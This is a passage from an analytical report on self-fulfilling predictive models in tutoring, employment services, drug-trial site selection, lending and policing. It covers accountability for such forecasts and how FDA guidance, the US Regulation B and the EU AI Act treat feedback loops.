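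Predicting which individual students will struggle can add less when schools are more unequal. Suppose two schools have 100 students each and the district can tutor 100 students. If 80 students are struggling in one school and 10 in the other, tutoring everyone in the first school reaches 80 of the 90, so a model that found 85 would add only five. If 45 are struggling in each school, tutoring one whole school reaches 45, and a model that found 75 would add 30. A small budget also favours school averages, because the district can spend it all in the worst-off school. The Wisconsin study described earlier fits this pattern, since facts about schools and districts identified struggling students almost as well as individual records did.

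An agency may also have to choose between a better model and more training places. Suppose a service has 100 places, and 60 go to people whose risk of long-term unemployment falls by 25 percentage points, while 40 go to people who don't benefit. The programme then prevents 15 cases. A better model that directed 70 of the places to people who benefit would prevent 2.5 more. Fifty extra places would prevent about six more if half of them went to people who benefit. The better choice depends on what each costs, and a model may be far cheaper than fifty places.

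Perdomo analysed the trade-off between improving predictions and expanding capacity in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) extended the analysis in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, using German unemployment records, and found that extra capacity often does more good than a modest gain in accuracy. These comparisons are useful when an agency might buy a better model because it is easier than paying for more help.

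### Who answers for a self-fulfilling prediction

When a forecast helps cause a bad outcome, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace this to what they call a process mistake, which is treating something as fixed when one's own activity influences it. A credit-scoring company makes this mistake if it assumes that its score measures a borrower's risk without affecting it. If the score then helps cause a default, the company can say that it only made a prediction, and the lender can say that it only acted on one. Neither intended the default, and each sees only part of the process.

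King and Mertens think common business advice makes this worse. They quote a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends keeping statisticians separate from the managers who use their results. They would rather the two groups coordinate, with somebody responsible for the whole process.

People also have no reason to investigate a forecast that comes true. King and Mertens imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots, unaware that a software bug has made the forecasts random. One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots, records more crime there, and concludes that the software works. Another changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many. Recorded crime there is no higher than elsewhere, so this captain soon suspects a fault. A third sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, records little crime there, and also suspects a fault.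 Only the first captain, who relied most on the forecasts, doesn't discover that they are worthless. With a held-out group, that captain would get the same warning as the others.

King and Mertens compare process mistakes to implicit bias because, in both cases, people may not be fully to blame for an effect they were unaware of, but they can learn to look for it. They add that the captain perhaps should have foreseen such a simple loop. A police force or lender that buys such a system today has less excuse for not knowing about these effects, because research on them has been published for years.

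Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, place duties on both developers and users. They discuss tools such as COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and argue that these tools may affect whether defendants reoffend. They propose a requirement called *explainability-in-context*, under which it must be clear how a tool interacts with the institutions and people around it, as well as how it calculates a score. Khosrowi and colleagues (2025) say that research on algorithmic fairness has concentrated on bias and discrimination and paid little attention to how tools affect the outcomes they predict.

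Counterfactual predictions would make it easier to hold people to account. If a caseworker sees only a 57.5% chance that Ben will stay unemployed, they can refuse him a training place and say he was likely to stay unemployed anyway. But if they see a 70% chance without training and 45% with it, they have to explain why someone else needed the place more.

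## What the law asks of predictors that shape their own data

Laws differ on whether an organisation must show how its model affects people. Most rules on forecasting models require proof of accuracy, which an organisation can often provide even when its model is harmful. Evidence is more likely to expose a self-fulfilling predictor if it includes data that the predictor's decisions did not affect, such as outcomes for applicants the model would have refused.

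### Is choosing hospitals "resource allocation"?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and oversees their trials, published draft guidance in January 2025 for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as "resource allocation", but only for uses that "do not impact patient safety, drug quality, or the reliability of results" from a study.

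A drug company can argue that a model for ranking trial sites falls outside the guidance because it determines where money and staff go and produces no data about the drug. In a randomised trial, patients at each hospital are randomly assigned to get the drug or not, so the comparison is fair among the people who took part, whichever hospitals the company chose. The guidance's wording supports this reading. It defines "reliable" data for building a model as "accurate, complete, and traceable", and puts having enough representative participants under a separate heading, relevance.

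On the other side, the choice of hospitals determines who takes part in the trial, and so whether it can detect that a drug works poorly in some group. The guidance also defines regulatory decision-making to include actions companies take to comply with FDA rules, and one of those rules (21 CFR 312.53) requires sponsors to select only investigators "qualified by training and experience". Using a model to make that judgement could affect patient safety.

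The guidance probably doesn't cover a model that ranks hospitals for speed if staff vet the doctors afterwards. It is more likely to apply if the model replaces that vetting, or if the model's choices leave out patients in whom the drug may act differently. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

None of this is binding, and even final guidance would only be a recommendation. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version in its entries up to 20 October 2026, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still lists the document as a draft. The pace of further work is uncertain because the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* The agency does plan separate guidance on checking AI software used in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according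 to Eglovitch (2026) in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

### What the drug regulators would see

If a site-ranking model does fall under the guidance, the company would state the question the model is used to answer and the model's exact role, then rate the model's risk. Risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. A ranking that alone determines which hospitals take part has high influence, but a company would probably rate the consequences of skipping a good hospital as modest. The FDA would then expect less documentation than for a high-risk model.

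The company would also report accuracy measures such as the AUC, calculated on test data independent of the data used to build the model. The guidance suggests using data from a different clinical trial. This guards against overfitting, but the other trial also has enrolment figures only for hospitals that a sponsor chose.

The guidance also asks companies to explain how they established their labels, meaning the recorded outcomes, which could reveal more. FRAMM's designers would have had to tell the FDA that their site-ranking network, described earlier, used data in which they recorded zero patients for investigators who had not taken part in the trial. A reviewer could then ask how the model performs without the invented zeros.

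The guidance gives its own example of a forecast that can affect the data. A drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant was observed in hospital for 24 hours. The company now wants a model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The FDA rates this as high risk because the model alone decides and a mistake could kill someone.

The first test of such a model can be sound, since staff watched everyone in the earlier trials. Later records are less complete. Suppose the model sends 1,000 people home and 20 of them develop early signs of the reaction. Hospital staff would have recorded all 20, but at home only 12 feel ill enough to report it, and the other eight recover without noticing. The recorded rate is 1.2% instead of 2%, and a model retrained on those records would send home people with a higher true risk than before.

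The guidance recommends monitoring models that stay in use. It warns of "data drift", in which new data differ from the data a model learned from, and says a company may need to retrain and retest the model. It doesn't distinguish between drift with outside causes and drift the model itself causes, which retraining can make worse.

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) asks for assessments of "the complete system including human-AI interactions", followed by scheduled monitoring "to address data drift". The principles don't mention feedback loops. Assessing the complete system could mean comparing decisions and outcomes with and without the model, which would reveal its effect. But a company could also satisfy the principle by measuring how accurate its staff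 are when they use the model.

### Diversity plans that never took effect

Another American law, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, could have exposed a skewed choice of hospitals without anyone examining the model. It requires a diversity action plan for major trials. According to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*, the company must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, justify them, and explain how it will meet them.

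A company can base such goals on who has the disease, which doesn't depend on where earlier trials took place. If a group makes up 15% of patients with a disease but 5% of a trial's participants, the gap is visible even if the ranking model scored well on its own data. The gap wouldn't show whether the model, the hospitals or the patients' own choices caused it, but a company required to close it would probably have to try new sites.

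The duty has never applied to any trial because the FDA has not issued final guidance. AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order* quotes the statute, which covers only trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days "after the publication of final guidance". The FDA published a draft in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 and restored it the next month under a court order.

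In December 2025 the FDA instead finalised guidance on participation in trials, replacing a 2020 document about "enhancing the diversity of clinical trial populations". The law firm King & Spalding notes that the new version doesn't mention diversity. *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026), a blog post by the trial recruitment company DecenTrialz, says the guidance still urges sponsors to enrol people who resemble the drug's future users in age, sex, race and ethnicity, but doesn't require a plan. In July 2026 some members of Congress asked the FDA to put the 2022 law into effect.

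### Credit after the end of the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, meaning that a lending practice could be illegal because of its effects even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

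Under this "effects test", a challenger first had to show that a practice burdened a protected group more than others. The lender could then answer that the practice met a legitimate business need. The practice was still illegal if the lender could reasonably have met that need equally well in a less discriminatory way.

A self-fulfilling model could do well at the second step. The lender described earlier moves a group of borrowers from 8% interest to 15%, which raises their default rate from 10% to 16%. If most of that group belongs to a protected class, the lender can defend the higher rate by pointing to the 16%. At the third step, a challenger can answer that the 8% rate is less discriminatory and also loses the lender less money. If defaulters pay nothing back and the rates cover the life of the loan, the lender loses $2.80 on every $100 it lends at 8%, and $3.40 at 15%. To prove this,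 the challenger needs a counterfactual prediction of default at 8%, but the effects test gave both sides a reason to look for one.

The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule issued in April 2026 and in force since 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral factor is still illegal if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A lender whose model raises defaults through the prices it sets usually has no such intention and may not know about the effect.

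The CFPB argues that it had to bring the regulation into line with the Act's wording, which it reads as covering only intentional discrimination. The NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, that the Supreme Court had already read similar words in employment law as covering disparate impact, and that, according to congressional reports from the 1970s, lawmakers wanted the same approach for credit. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a borrower can still ask a judge to accept the older interpretation.

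Regulation B also requires a lender that uses age as a factor in a credit score to revalidate the score periodically and keep it "adjusted as necessary to maintain predictive ability". A self-fulfilling model easily meets this requirement because its predictions help cause the outcomes used to validate it.

### Lending to people the data leave out

The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders make loans to disadvantaged groups they would otherwise turn away or charge more. These programmes produce repayment records for people missing from the lender's files. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join. If they use another trait, such as age, they must show that it would have kept each participant from getting credit without the programme. NCLC expects most for-profit lenders to give up these programmes.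 The requirements for programmes run by non-profit organisations or authorised by law have not changed.

This affects the proposal by Valdrighi and colleagues, described earlier, to use a lower cutoff for Black applicants. Setting cutoffs by race is intentional unequal treatment, which the Act forbids outside a special programme. Commercial lenders can no longer base such a programme on race. The new restrictions don't apply to exploration by lottery. A lender that approves one in ten, at random, of all the applicants its model refuses can learn how those applicants repay without selecting anyone by race or sex.

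Other laws preserve parts of the effects test. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home repair loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not overturn the Court's decision. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers depend on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes, and Maryland added discriminatory effect to its fair housing law in May 2026. A national lender may therefore have to justify a model's effects in New York but not in a state with weaker law.

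The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court in Washington, DC, to overturn the rule. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue it, and that the agency allowed only 32 days for comment and did not properly answer the more than 60,000 comments it received. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so the rule took effect on schedule.

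### The AI Act's duty on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these laws that mentions feedback loops. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists many of these, including AI used to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except for fraud detection. The annex does not list choosing trial sites, and Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) concludes that most uses of AI in developing and selling medicines fall outside the high-risk rules.

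Article 15 applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also deal with any feedback loops that remain.

Lenders usually retrain a model offline. Analysts fit a new version to recent loans, test it and then replace the old one, which never changes while in use. It is unclear whether such a model "continues to learn". The Act's introductory recitals suggest that it does not, because they describe adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". The Act's phrase "continues to learn" would also exclude very few commercial models if every periodic update counted as continued learning.

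The article's purpose supports the opposite conclusion, because a feedback loop runs through the data whether a program updates the model every night or an analyst does so every year. The repeated retraining that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analysed in 2020 is done offline, and in the example given earlier it doubled a lender's default rate. The article also doesn't require the learning to be automatic. A court might well decide that a scheduled system that retrains and replaces its own model continues to learn, but that a model analysts rebuild by hand every few years is a series of separate products.

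Article 10, a less noticed provision, makes the answer matter less because it applies whether or not a system continues to learn. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A lender that refits its model to loans the old model priced should therefore have to consider how those prices affected the records. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent them from complying with the Act, which could include the missing outcomes of refused applicants.

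Both articles are about bias, but a self-fulfilling forecast need not be statistically biased. Once the lender in the retraining example settles on its stable forecast, its records contain no error, and it discriminates against nobody because all its borrowers are alike. A regulator who wanted to apply the articles to this case would have to argue that higher interest and avoidable defaults harm borrowers' rights. Banks must also assess the likely effects of credit-scoring AI on fundamental rights before they start using it, and they could use that assessment to examine whether the price of a loan changes the risk of default.

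These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, so no court has yet had to decide what "continue to learn" means.

### Forecasts of crime in Europe

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

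A list like Chicago's would risk breaking this ban if a score alone put people on it. The word "solely" leaves room for argument, because a police force could add an officer's review or evidence from an investigation. The tool might then move from the banned category to the high-risk list, which includes predictions of offending "not solely" based on profiling. As with the American border stops, much would depend on whether the officer really made a separate judgement.

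Forecasts about places mostly fall outside both the ban and the high-risk list. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, predicting where crimes will happen does not, in principle, involve assessing an individual, and the high-risk list has no entry for ranking streets or districts. The duties on feedback loops therefore seem not to cover systems like PredPol, although the research on runaway feedback in police patrols is mainly about them. The Act could still cover a system that also scores a district's residents.

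### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | FDA draft guidance | Regulation B since July 2026 | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | Recommended | Required for scores that use age | Required |
| Records of cases the model passed over | Not mentioned | Applications, usually for 25 months | Logs of the system's use, for at least six months |
| Outcomes for those cases | Not mentioned | Not required | Not required, but possibly a gap to identify |
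| Outcomes with and without the model | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Search for feedback loops | Not mentioned | Not required | Required |

None of these rules requires a randomised comparison or a held-out group, either of which would appear in the fourth row. The AI Act comes closest, since a developer that has to reduce feedback loops needs some way to measure them. But the developer could still respond with a written analysis of its existing records, which might not contain the information needed to measure the loops.

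A lender may need two years to learn which loans default, but it could delete the logs of its model's decisions after six months. However, the Act requires users to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for a credit model a regulator could reasonably read that as the life of the loan.
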